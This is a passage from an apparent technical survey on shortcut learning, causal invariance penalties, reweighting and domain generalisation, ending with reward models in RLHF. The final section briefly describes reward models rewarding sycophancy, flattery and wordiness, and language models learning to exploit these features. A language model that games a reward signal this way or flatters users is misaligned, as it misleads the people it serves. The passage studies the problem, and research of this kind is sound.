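Without the weights, the penalty would discourage the network from distinguishing the species. Suppose gulls appear in 90 per cent of the images with water and 10 per cent of those with land. A representation that records only the species then has very different distributions on the two backgrounds, so its unweighted penalty is large. After weighting, half the birds on each background are gulls, and the penalty on this representation is zero. For linear classifiers, Makar and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier always has a positive unweighted penalty, so a strict enough limit on the penalty excludes that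 classifier.

The penalty also makes the weights more effective. With unlimited data the weights would be enough by themselves, but when the link is strong they greatly reduce the effective sample size. The penalty reduces the number of classifiers that could fit the data. In the linear case, let Δ be the difference between the average images on the two backgrounds. If the MMD is at most τ, the part of the classifier's weight vector that points along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. Suppose images vary up to three times as far along Δ as in the other directions combined. Setting τ to zero then lowers the bound on overfitting by a factor of √10, as much as ten times the data would. This compares two upper bounds, so the actual reduction in overfitting could be smaller.

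The penalty also limits how much a shift can increase the loss. If the representation determines the label and the MMD's function class is rich enough, the loss under any link between label and background exceeds the loss with no link by less than 2τ.

A network can overfit the penalty by matching the two distributions only on the training images. Makar and colleagues therefore measure the MMD on five held-out parts of the data, discard every setting where it differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate remaining setting. With only five measurements, the test has little power, so some settings that pass may still produce networks that depend on the background.

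### Birds on the wrong background

In the waterbirds experiment, Makar and colleagues pasted gulls and warblers onto photographs of water and land so that bird and background matched in 90 per cent of the training images. They then flipped 1 per cent of the labels at random. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on a large general collection, and repeated the experiment 20 times with new splits and new combinations of birds and backgrounds. They tested each trained network on several test sets, in which the link between label and background ranged from strong to reversed.

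They report the results as curves. The full method did best, and its lead was greatest where the test link differed most from the training link. Among the methods without an MMD penalty, weighting did best. In tests that removed parts of the full method, replacing the weighted penalty with an unweighted one hurt performance most. A version with no weights in either training or model selection was fairly stable across test sets but performed poorly on all of them, as expected from the argument about blurred species.

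The penalty also helped when the training data had no link between bird and background, which fits the theory that it reduces overfitting. That result depended on clear backgrounds. For the main experiment, the researchers picked 200 land and 300 water photographs and produced 19,000 variants by rotating, zooming and changing the brightness. With the full, messier set of landscapes, no method was clearly better when the training data had no link, though the penalty's advantage under a 90 per cent link largely remained.

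### Pneumonia and the patient's sex

In a less artificial test, Y is a chest X-ray, T is pneumonia or no finding, and X is the patient's sex. Makar and colleagues left out most women without pneumonia, so that 90 per cent of the women in the training data had pneumonia, compared with 10 per cent of the men. In the shifted test data, half of each sex had it. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Standard errors over five runs are in brackets.

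| Training | Sex no longer predicts pneumonia | Same link as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| Weights only | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| Penalty only | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |

Two other methods did worse than the full method in both columns. A penalty computed separately within each label scored 0.71 and 0.73, and REx, which penalises differences in loss between groups, scored 0.57 and 0.60.

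Ordinary training is a weak baseline here. Thirty per cent of the training patients had pneumonia, so a classifier using sex alone would score about 0.86 when the link holds. The ordinary network reached only 0.71, with large differences between runs, so it had not learned the shortcut properly. Some of its deficit under shift must therefore come from poor training. The comparison with weights alone is more informative. Adding the penalty to the weights raised the score under shift from 0.69 to 0.75, about three standard errors, and barely lowered it when the link held.

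None of these classifiers is fully invariant. AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed within each label, so a classifier that used only Y* would have the same AUROC in both columns. The full method's AUROC fell by 0.10 when the link disappeared, compared with 0.17 for weights alone, so the method reduced the reliance on sex but did not remove it.

### When features mix the label and the background

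The proof of invariance depends on Y*, a part of the image that carries everything about the label and nothing about the background. Puli and colleagues show what can go wrong without it. An earlier section described their example, in which a model predicts a number T from noisy versions of T − X and T + X. The full specification, with variances as the second entry in each bracket, is:

- T ~ N(0, 1)
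- X ~ N(kT, 0.5)
- Y₁ ~ N(T − X, 1.5)
- Y₂ ~ N(T + X, 0.5)

The number k sets the link between X and T. Suppose we could train on unlimited data with k = 0, which is exactly the randomised distribution. The standard formula for Gaussian variables then gives the best prediction of T as

(6Y₁ + 10Y₂) / 23,

with a variance of 7/23, or about 0.30. Y₂ counts for more because it is less noisy. Substituting T − X and T + X shows that the prediction averages (16T + 4X)/23, so some of X remains in it. When k = 0 this remainder is harmless noise, and accepting it is worthwhile because it lets the model rely more on the better measurement. When X depends on T again, the remainder becomes a shortcut. The prediction then averages (16 + 4k)T/23, which shrinks to zero at k = −4 and points the wrong way below that.

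The table gives the expected log loss for four models. A model that always predicts N(0, 1) has a loss of 1.42.

| k at test time | Ordinary, trained at k = 1 | Randomised | Randomised, using only Y₁ + Y₂ | Randomised, also given X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| −1 | 2.23 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| −3 | 6.01 | 1.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 5.62 | 1.57 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

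The randomised model does much better than one trained the ordinary way, but it still does worse than guessing when k is above 5.63 or below −2.13. (Puli and colleagues mistakenly give the limits as 5 and −1, but this does not affect their argument.) Overconfidence causes part of this failure. At k = −3 the randomised model's mean squared error is 0.89, slightly better than the 1.00 from guessing, but its predicted variance remains 0.30.

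### The condition that repairs it

A representation Φ(Y) is guaranteed never to do worse than guessing if it is what Puli and colleagues call uncorrelating, meaning that T is independent of X given Φ(Y) under the randomised distribution. The pair (Y₁, Y₂) is not uncorrelating, because knowing X would let us add it to Y₁ and subtract it from Y₂ to measure T better. The sum Y₁ + Y₂ is uncorrelating, because X cancels and leaves 2T plus noise. Using only the sum raises the loss at k = 0 from 0.82 to 0.87, but the loss is then 0.87 for every k.

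Many representations can meet the condition, including useless ones such as a constant. Puli and colleagues prove that if one of them makes all the others redundant once X is known, it is the best of them under every possible link. It also carries the most information of them about the label under the randomised distribution, so one can find it with randomised data alone, without knowing which link will hold at test time.

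A classifier that also receives X, as in CMLE, meets the condition automatically, because learning X adds nothing once X is part of the input. Puli and colleagues note that the combined input is then optimal too. In the Gaussian example, such a model can remove X from both measurements, and its loss is 0.77 for every k. The same applies to CMLE's classifier for sentence inference, as long as the network keeps the necessary information from the premise.

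An image classifier can meet the condition without a separate background label if the image reveals the background exactly, as with a gull in front of an obvious lake. An X-ray image, however, may reveal the machine's settings only imprecisely.

### Nuisance-randomised distillation

Puli and colleagues turned the theory into a method called nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), which has two steps.

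1. **Randomise.** Train a network to estimate p(t | x), and use its estimates to weight the examples. The network that sets an example's weight must not have trained on that example. If it had memorised the labels, it would give each of them a probability of 1, and the weights would leave the link in place.
2. **Distil.** Train the classifier on the weighted data, with a penalty on the mutual information between X and the pair (T, Φ(Y)). An extra network, the critic, estimates this quantity by learning to distinguish real combinations of image, label and background from ones with a randomly swapped background.

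The penalty is stricter than the theory requires, because it also forces Φ(Y) to be independent of X. Puli and colleagues chose it because training with the weaker requirement can get stuck on representations that do not predict the label. They also prove that the stricter requirement can reduce performance. Suppose a yes-or-no feature matches the label 90 per cent of the time when X is negative and 50 per cent of the time when X is positive, and the image shows the sign of X. A classifier that uses the sign to decide when to rely on the feature is right 70 per cent of the time when labels are random. Under the stricter requirement, no classifier can do better than chance, because nothing predicts the label where X is positive, and independence from X then means that the representation cannot predict it where X is negative either.

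Because a network estimates p(t | x), X can contain much more information than a yes-or-no label. Puli and colleagues used the outer 14 pixels on each side of the picture as X for photographs of birds, and the outer 4 pixels of a 32-pixel-wide image for chest X-rays, so nobody had to label the backgrounds by hand.

The experiments tested the method with a 90 per cent link between label and background in training and the reverse link at test time. In the coloured digits task, the colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in training, while the digit determines the label only 75 per cent of the time. In the X-ray task, most pneumonia images come from one source and most healthy ones from another. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over ten runs, and guessing would score about 50.

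| Task | Ordinary: link as in training | Ordinary: link reversed | NuRD: link as in training | NuRD: link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Waterbirds | 91 | 66 | 85 | 83 |
| Chest X-rays | 89 | 37 | 75 | 61 |

On the coloured digits, NuRD reached the best score possible without using colour. A bird classifier trained on data with no link between label and background scored 90 per cent, so NuRD recovered about 17 of the 24 points that ordinary training lost. These results resemble the worked example with contexts a and b, where the corrected classifier was less accurate under the original link but more stable when the link changed.

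The X-ray result is weaker. Accuracy still fell by 14 points when the link reversed, which suggests the border of the image does not capture everything that differs between the two sources. Puli and colleagues say 61 per cent accuracy is too low for clinical use. The test set has 400 images, so the score has a standard error of about 2.4 points from the choice of images alone. The 24-point gain over ordinary training is far larger than that.

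The generative variant, which creates new images instead of weighting the existing ones, scored 68 per cent on the reversed coloured digits and 41 per cent on the reversed X-rays. For the birds, classifiers trained on generated pictures did no better than chance on real ones, perhaps because the generator had only 3,510 training images. Weighting worked better in all three tasks, so a generator has to be good before it can replace weighting.

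### Estimating a background label that nobody recorded

Both methods require someone to name the shortcut before training. Makar and colleagues accept this as a limitation, since deciding which features a classifier should ignore requires knowledge of the problem. More recent work tries to reduce this effort by either estimating the missing label or searching for the shortcut.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, start from networks that score an image for concepts a person can understand, such as "beach" or "grass", and then predict the label from those scores. An expert marks the concepts that should not affect the prediction. Their method, CBDebug, uses each image's scores on the marked concepts as a substitute for X.

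These scores are continuous and there may be many of them, so CBDebug cannot count combinations and uses permutation weighting instead. It copies the dataset, randomly shuffles the labels in the copy, and trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that a given pair of label and scores came from the shuffled copy. The weight is η / (1 − η). Shuffled pairs follow p(t) · p(x) and real ones follow p(t, x), so a perfect classifier gives the weight that Makar and colleagues use. For example, if two equally common birds match their background 90 per cent of the time, each of the two mismatched combinations makes up 25 per cent of the shuffled data but only 5 per cent of the real data, so η is 0.83 and the weight is 5.

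Large weights on a few images can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some of the common images. For example, it pastes bamboo from a land background into a picture of a waterbird on water. Enouen and Galhotra report that weighting and altering images together improved worst-group accuracy by up to 26 per cent over the original model. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and background that the classifier handles worst. This was the largest gain across several datasets and models.

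Errors in an estimated background label can weaken the correction substantially. Suppose bird and background match in 90 per cent of images, and the estimated background is right 80 per cent of the time, regardless of the bird. Weighting makes the estimate independent of the label, but the true background still matches the bird in 83 per cent of the weighted data. If the estimate is right 95 per cent of the time, they match in 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for weights based on the true background. A check that the estimate is independent of the label can therefore succeed even when much of the shortcut remains.

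### Searching for unnamed shortcuts

CBDebug still relies on a person to recognise a bad concept. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this step for text. Their procedure has four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
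3. For each remaining pattern, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.
4. The confirmed patterns define groups for retraining, with equal numbers for every combination of pattern and label.

The last stage makes the pattern independent of the label, so the pattern takes the place that the background has in the bird experiments.

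On MultiNLI, the procedure selected ten patterns, including word overlap between the two sentences, negation in the hypothesis and the length of the hypothesis. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model used a pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of the associated label are ten times higher when this pattern is present. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not show that a model has learned it.

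Ravuru and Srivastava then tested several corrections on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words wrongly suggest entailment. A product of experts with extra weights for the groups raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent and RoBERTa's from 74.5 to 78.6. BERT's accuracy varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three seeds. CMLE would leave many of these patterns in place.

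They also applied the procedure to CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of certain groups of people predict toxicity. BERT's accuracy on the worst of 16 combinations of label and group rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 per cent. An earlier study reached 70.1 per cent using groups labelled by hand. Their correction retrains only the network's last layer on the balanced groups.

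A simpler search for single words that predict the label, using the same statistical test, reached 68.2 per cent. Much of the gain therefore does not require a language model to propose patterns. With a product of experts as the correction, a search for single words did better than UNMASK, at 69.3 per cent against 66.0.

Such a search can find only patterns that a short rule can express. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot find shortcuts based on topic, style or other aspects of meaning. When an example contains several patterns, the editor removes them together, so the measured effect may exceed that of any single pattern. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

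In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) first turn sound into text because it has no words to search. They find the moments in a clip that most affect the classifier's output, have six audio models describe them, and use a language model to collect descriptions that recur within a class. They count a description only if at least three of the six models support it.

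In each of five purpose-built datasets, one sound always occurs with another in the training clips, such as applause with laughter. In four of them, the classifier did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was missing. For flowing liquid, which had occurred with a woman's speech, average recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The procedure named the shortcut in three of these four cases, but described wind behind birdsong only as a "continuous sound". In the fifth dataset, which paired dogs with a ticking clock, the classifier had not learned the shortcut and the procedure did not report one.

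Some of the descriptions were wrong, including "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog, so a person still has to listen to the clips. The method also leaves the classifier unchanged. Correcting the classifier would require labeling each training clip for the sound the search found, and errors in those labels would weaken the weights, as they do for images.

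## Experiments on causal direction: whether the label causes the input

CMLE assumes that the label helps produce the text, as when a crowd worker writes a hypothesis to fit a given label. In other datasets the text comes first, and readers' reactions to it become the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that these two situations need different training penalties, and that the wrong penalty can make a classifier depend more on a shortcut.

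Prediction is anti-causal when the label causes the input and causal when the input causes the label. T is still the label and Y is still the text. X is now a property that may affect Y but should not influence the prediction, such as the sentiment of a review.

### Counterfactual invariance

Practitioners often test a classifier by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. If "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food", the predicted sentiment of a restaurant review should stay the same. Veitch and colleagues turn this test into a definition. Let Y(x) be the text as it would have been if X had been set to x and everything else had stayed fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to X if, with probability 1,

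f(Y(x)) = f(Y(x′)) for all x and x′.

Unlike CMLE's "counterfactual examples", these are counterfactuals in Pearl's strict sense.

In the causal example, a classifier reads a product review and predicts whether readers will vote it helpful. Readers vote after reading the review, so the text causes the label. If changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, the classifier is not invariant to sentiment. In the anti-causal example, a classifier predicts a film's star rating from a review, which the reviewer wrote to explain the rating. The test for invariance to genre replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor.

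In both examples, X can predict T although neither causes the other. One reason is a hidden common cause, such as a type of product that attracts both upbeat reviewers and generous voters. The other is how the data were selected. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but horror films do only when they are excellent, genre will predict the rating within the dataset.

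### Two conditions that usually conflict

An invariant classifier can use only Y*, the part of the text that X does not affect. Nobody observes both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that ordinary data can check. Their Theorem 3.2 states that a counterfactually invariant classifier satisfies:

- f(Y) ⊥ X | T, if prediction is anti-causal;
- f(Y) ⊥ X, if prediction is causal and X and T may share a hidden common cause but there is no selection;
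- f(Y) ⊥ X | T, if prediction is causal, there may be selection but no hidden common cause, and the link between X and T is "purely spurious", meaning that the rest of the text adds nothing about T once one knows Y* and X.

In the anti-causal case, Y* and X are connected only through the label. If romantic comedies have higher ratings in the dataset, their reviews contain more praise, but this difference disappears among reviews with the same rating. In the causal case with a hidden common cause, Y* and X start out independent, and T is an effect of both Y* and the hidden cause. Comparing only cases with the same T links Y* and X, because fixing a common effect makes its causes dependent.

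Suppose half the reviews on a site are positive reviews of books and the other half are negative reviews of clothing. Half of each kind are detailed and the rest are vague. Readers find 90 per cent of the detailed book reviews and 50 per cent of the vague ones helpful. For clothing, the figures are 50 and 10 per cent. A classifier that uses only the level of detail makes the same mix of predictions for positive and negative reviews, so it is invariant to sentiment and satisfies f(Y) ⊥ X. But it fails the condition that applies to anti-causal data, because among the helpful reviews, 83 per cent of the negative ones are detailed and only 64 per cent of the positive ones are.

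For an anti-causal example, suppose the label T and X are each 0 or 1 equally often and match in 30 per cent of cases, and that Y* matches T 80 per cent of the time, whatever the value of X. A classifier that follows Y* is invariant, but its predictions are still correlated with X, since it predicts label 1 for 38 per cent of texts with X = 1 and 62 per cent of those with X = 0.

With two labels, any classifier that satisfies f(Y) ⊥ X | T has a gap between the two groups of

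[p(T = 1 | X = 1) − p(T = 1 | X = 0)] × [p(f = 1 | T = 1) − p(f = 1 | T = 0)].

Here the gap is −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24. The gap is zero only if X does not predict T or the predictions do not depend on T, so a useful classifier cannot satisfy both conditions on data that contain a shortcut.

The same conflict arises in research on fairness. When X is a protected attribute such as sex, f(Y) ⊥ X is called demographic parity and f(Y) ⊥ X | T is called equalized odds. The theorem implies that a counterfactually fair classifier satisfies one or the other condition, depending on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether this is the right ethical basis for choosing between them.

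### The two penalties

For X and T with two values each, Veitch and colleagues turn the conditions into penalties based on the maximum mean discrepancy:

- marginal penalty = MMD( p(f(Y) | X = 0), p(f(Y) | X = 1) )
- conditional penalty = Σ_t MMD( p(f(Y) | X = 0, T = t), p(f(Y) | X = 1, T = t) )

The training loss is the ordinary loss plus the penalty that matches the causal structure, estimated on each mini-batch. The training data must record X or a stand-in for it. The marginal penalty also suits anti-causal data if the data are weighted so that X no longer predicts T, as Makar and colleagues do for images.

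A penalty of zero is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. For example, changing the sentiment might turn a tenth of all predictions from "helpful" to "unhelpful" and another tenth the other way. These changes can cancel, so the distributions stay equal even though a fifth of the individual predictions have changed. A classifier can also respond to values of X that never occurred in training, and a hidden common cause of X and Y can mask an effect of X. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap between a zero penalty and invariance as a fundamental limit of observational data.

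### When invariance helps and when it discards information

New data may have the same causal graph and overall label frequencies as the training data but a different link between X and T. In the anti-causal case, as with the bird photographs, p(Y* | T) does not change, so the best invariant classifier on the training data is also the best invariant classifier on the new data.

Causal prediction needs more assumptions. The link must be purely spurious, and if there is a hidden common cause, its effect on the label must simply add to the text's effect. In the books and clothing example, detail raises the chance of a helpful vote by 40 percentage points for both products. If only book buyers cared about detail, the average effect of detail would depend on the share of books on the site, and a classifier trained on one mix of products would be wrong for another.

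The guarantee covers only comparisons between invariant classifiers. Suppose a phrase appears in a review exactly when the film is both good and a comedy. In every dataset, the phrase proves that the film is good, but an invariant classifier must ignore it because changing the genre would remove it. Similarly, if enthusiasm leads people to write longer and more useful reviews, a classifier that is invariant to sentiment ignores a real cause of helpfulness. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case loss if, in addition to the earlier conditions, the link is purely spurious and every value of X occurs with more than one label.

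### Tests on marked words and product reviews

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with each penalty at several strengths. In the first test, they attached a random mark to common words in Amazon clothing reviews, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" when X was 1. They selected reviews so that the mark matched the label, a high or low rating, in 30 per cent of cases. A classifier could therefore be right 70 per cent of the time by predicting the opposite of the mark.

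Swapping the mark produces an exact counterfactual. With the conditional penalty, which suits these anti-causal data and reduced accuracy only slightly, the swap changed 1.4 per cent of predicted labels (about 52 of 3,699 test reviews). With the marginal penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8 per cent (about 104 reviews), and strong penalties greatly reduced accuracy. The difference is too large to come from the choice of test reviews alone, but only repeated training runs would show how much each rate varies.

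The next tests used real sentiment, with the star rating as a proxy. The causal task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful. The anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, usually lack. X and T again matched in 30 per cent of training examples. To measure sensitivity, the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives, a cruder change than swapping a mark.

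In both tasks, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they were with no penalty. The earlier example with 38 and 62 per cent may explain why. In that example, a classifier that ignores X still has a positive marginal penalty, which can be removed only by predicting label 1 more often when X = 1 and less often when X = 0. A strong marginal penalty can therefore make a network use sentiment in the opposite direction instead of ignoring it.

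The researchers also varied the link between sentiment and label at test time. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the link moved away from its training value. In the helpfulness task, it was worse than chance when X and T matched in 80 per cent of cases. The matching penalty performed best under shift in both tasks, but it reduced accuracy somewhat on data like the training data.

These datasets suit the theory better than most natural ones would. The researchers controlled the link in the helpfulness task by making the number of votes that counted as "helpful" depend on the star rating. They also acknowledge that it is restrictive to assume Y* and X have no common cause of their own. If Y* and X do have one, the penalties remove more information than necessary.

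### Negation in MultiNLI

The last test used MultiNLI, with X recording whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not". The label came before the second sentence, so prediction was anti-causal. Veitch and colleagues measured accuracy for each of the six combinations of label and negation. The conditional penalty greatly improved the lowest of the six accuracies and only slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, so the lowest accuracy fell to zero.

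CMLE leaves this shortcut in place for the reason given earlier. The conditional penalty can reduce it because X is now the negation instead of the premise.

Deleting "not" from a sentence usually changes the correct label, so invariance to negation needs careful interpretation. Veitch and colleagues treat X as the writer's intention to use negation. A writer without that intention, asked to contradict "He is asleep", might write "He is awake" instead of "He is not asleep", and both replies should get the same label.

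### Where CMLE's graph fits

Wang and colleagues assume that the arrow runs from T to Y. Whether that is right depends on how people obtained the labels, so the correct direction can differ between datasets for the same task.

| Task | How the label arose | Does T cause Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, as in MultiNLI | A worker wrote a sentence to fit it | Yes |
| Sentence inference on existing pairs | A reader judged the finished pair | No |
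| Helpfulness of a review | Readers voted on the finished text | No |
| Diagnosis from an image | A laboratory test confirmed the disease | Yes, because the disease alters the image |
| Diagnosis from an image | A radiologist read the image | No, because the recorded label follows from the image |

Diagnosis from images, with labels from an independent test, fits the whole graph best. A patient's age (X) can affect both the risk of disease (T) and the appearance of the image (Y), and the disease also affects the image. MultiNLI has the arrow from T to Y, but an earlier section showed that it has almost no link from X to T to remove.

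The graph is wrong for helpfulness votes. Changing the votes would not change a review that someone has already written, so the potential outcome Y_t is the same text for every t. If votes were assigned at random, they would be unrelated to the text, and the best classifier under the true interventional distribution could do no better than guessing. Unconfoundedness also fails, because the text influences the label.

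CMLE's formulas can still be computed when the assumed causal graph is wrong. In the example of books and clothing, an ordinary classifier gives a detailed review a 90 per cent chance of being helpful if it is positive and 50 per cent if it is negative. Subtracting log p(t | x), with sentiment as X, changes these to 79 and 70 per cent. The best invariant classifier gives 70 per cent for both. The correction removes most of the dependence on sentiment here, but the result is neither invariant nor interventional, and we cannot predict from CMLE's theory how well the correction would work elsewhere.

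*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends that people who collect language data record whether the input or the label came first, or collect data in only one direction. In machine translation, for example, either sentence of a pair may be the original. The paper suggests adding a prefix to the input that marks the direction for the model.

### Simple balancing against invariance penalties

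Later tests have been less favourable to penalties. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem of Veitch and colleagues and apply it to text from two sources, such as two hospitals, where the source predicts the label. In their training data, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and they reversed this ratio in the test data. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of source and label, averaged over three datasets: drug abuse in clinical notes, hospital mortality and hate speech.

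| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% |
| Dropping examples until source and label are independent | 65% |
| Repeating examples until source and label are independent | 64% |
| MMD penalty | 58% |
| Adversarial penalty | 57% |
| Adversarial penalty within each label | 56% |

An adversarial penalty trains a second network to identify the source from the representation and rewards the first network for preventing this. The version applied within each label is the closest to the conditional penalty. On average it did slightly worse than ordinary training, improving on the clinical notes but doing worse on hate speech. Balancing does for source and label what the CMLE weights do for X and T, so these results favour reweighting over a penalty on the representation. Balancing becomes harder when X has many values, because the rarest combination limits how much data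 one can keep. Tan and colleagues also tested only one direction of shift.

### Do causal features predict better in new domains?

Other researchers recommend predicting a label only from its causes. The equation that produces the label should stay the same in a new hospital or state, so a classifier based on that equation's inputs should keep working. In CMLE's graph, X is a cause of the label T and Y is an effect, so following this advice would mean keeping X and ignoring Y, which is nearly the opposite of CMLE. Their approach relies on p(t | x) staying fixed, while CMLE relies on p(y | x, t) staying fixed.

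Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the advice on 16 tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, benefits and politics. They sorted the features using published research. For diabetes, they counted education as a cause and high blood pressure as an effect. They counted obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain.

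In all 16 tasks, models trained on every feature had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both the original domain and the new one. In seven tasks, models trained only on clear causes did little more than predict the most common label. In the five tasks that included likely effects of the label, adding these effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain, although the effects alone predicted no better than a constant guess in the original domain. Methods designed to find causal or invariant relationships, such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM), did not beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks that allowed the comparison.

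Nastl and Hardt doubt that the theory's assumptions hold in data of this kind, though they do not dispute the theory itself. They also offer a simple explanation. If every domain is a reweighting of every other, the same classifier has the lowest error in all of them. This holds if the weights depend only on the features. In the worked example with contexts a and b, reversing the shortcut also reweights the data, but the weights depend on the combination of context and label, and the best classifier changes completely.

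Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, including place of birth and race for predicting income, were among those whose relation to the label changed most between domains. Many of the features not classed as causal were stable. Either the classification was wrong or there were hidden confounders, and in both cases it is unsurprising that models with all the features did better.

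They also simulated an outcome that depends on one causal feature and several "non-causal" ones. The model with all features performed better when nothing changed, and the causal model performed better when the contribution of the other features changed sign. But the "non-causal" features would also be causes in an SCM, because they appear in the equation that generates the outcome. The simulation therefore shows the value of using stable features more than the value of using causal ones.

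*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that extra features help mainly by standing in for unrecorded confounders, such as a state's economic policies when predicting who receives food stamps. Across eight datasets, XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, had an accuracy in new domains of 69.9 per cent with clear causes, 76.7 with arguable causes and 77.0 with all features. Nearly all the gain came from features that may well be causes, which suggests that the strictest selection was too small.

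Their measurements of hidden confounding are weak evidence, because changes in the observed distributions can have other causes and some of the estimates are impossible. For diabetes, they report that the domain carries 2.13 units of information about the label once the features are known, but a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) finds that a benchmark can show an advantage for causal features only if the spurious correlations reverse in the new domain or become much noisier. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features did better only when the shift was strong.

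Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study the case where a few labelled examples from the new domain are also available. Incomplete causal knowledge yields a list of feature sets that might be stable. One trains a linear model on each set with plentiful data from the old domain, then uses the new examples to choose among the models. If the best model's expected squared error in the new domain is lower than the others' by a margin Δ, the number of new examples needed to choose it reliably is on the order of 1/Δ and grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a margin of 0.01, that means hundreds of examples, whereas simply picking the model with the lowest measured error may require tens of thousands.

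Kostin and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better. When the margin is too small for the number of new examples, causal knowledge cannot reliably improve the result, even if the list contains an excellent model. Causal knowledge helps most when the new domain is very different, because large shifts in the causal mechanisms produce large margins. After a small shift, the candidates perform almost equally well, and a few new examples are not enough to tell them apart.

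## Human preference data and reward models

To train a language model to give better answers, developers often start by collecting comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better answer. A reward model is a classifier that predicts these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and under the usual Bradley–Terry model the probability that the person prefers answer A to answer B is

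σ( r(X, A) − r(X, B) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73 per cent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

This makes a shortcut in a reward model more harmful than one in an ordinary classifier. If the reward model has learned that people tend to prefer long answers, the language model learns to write long ones, and its answers move away from the data in which length predicted preference. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) among the features that reward models exploit.

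Here X is the prompt, Y is the pair of answers and T is the person's choice. Y causes T, as with votes on a review's helpfulness, which is the reverse of CMLE's graph. If the two answers appear in random order, CMLE's correction would also have nothing to remove, because the prompt alone cannot predict whether the person will choose the first or the second, so p(t | x) is already one half. The shortcuts come from the answers and from the people who judge them.

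### People who write their own prompts

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) defines the treatment as the prompt together with both answers, and the outcome as the choice T. The potential outcome T(x, a, b) is the choice a person would make if shown prompt x with answers a and b. The consistency assumption is unchanged. Unconfoundedness now means that T(x, a, b) is independent of which texts the person saw, and positivity means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of occurring.

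Under these assumptions, the data determine only the difference between r(x, a) and r(x, b), because adding the same function of the prompt to both scores leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Unconfoundedness often fails because the person who judges the answers also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like such answers more than other people do. Suppose half of all users are experts, but experts write 90 per cent of the niche prompts. If 80 per cent of experts and 30 per cent of other users prefer the technical answer, it wins 75 per cent of the recorded comparisons. If niche prompts went to users at random, it would win 55 per cent. A reward model trained without information about who is asking learns the 75 per cent figure, however much data it has.

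If many non-experts start asking about niche topics, the 75 per cent figure will be too high. Recording expertise would solve this only if each group has judged every kind of text.

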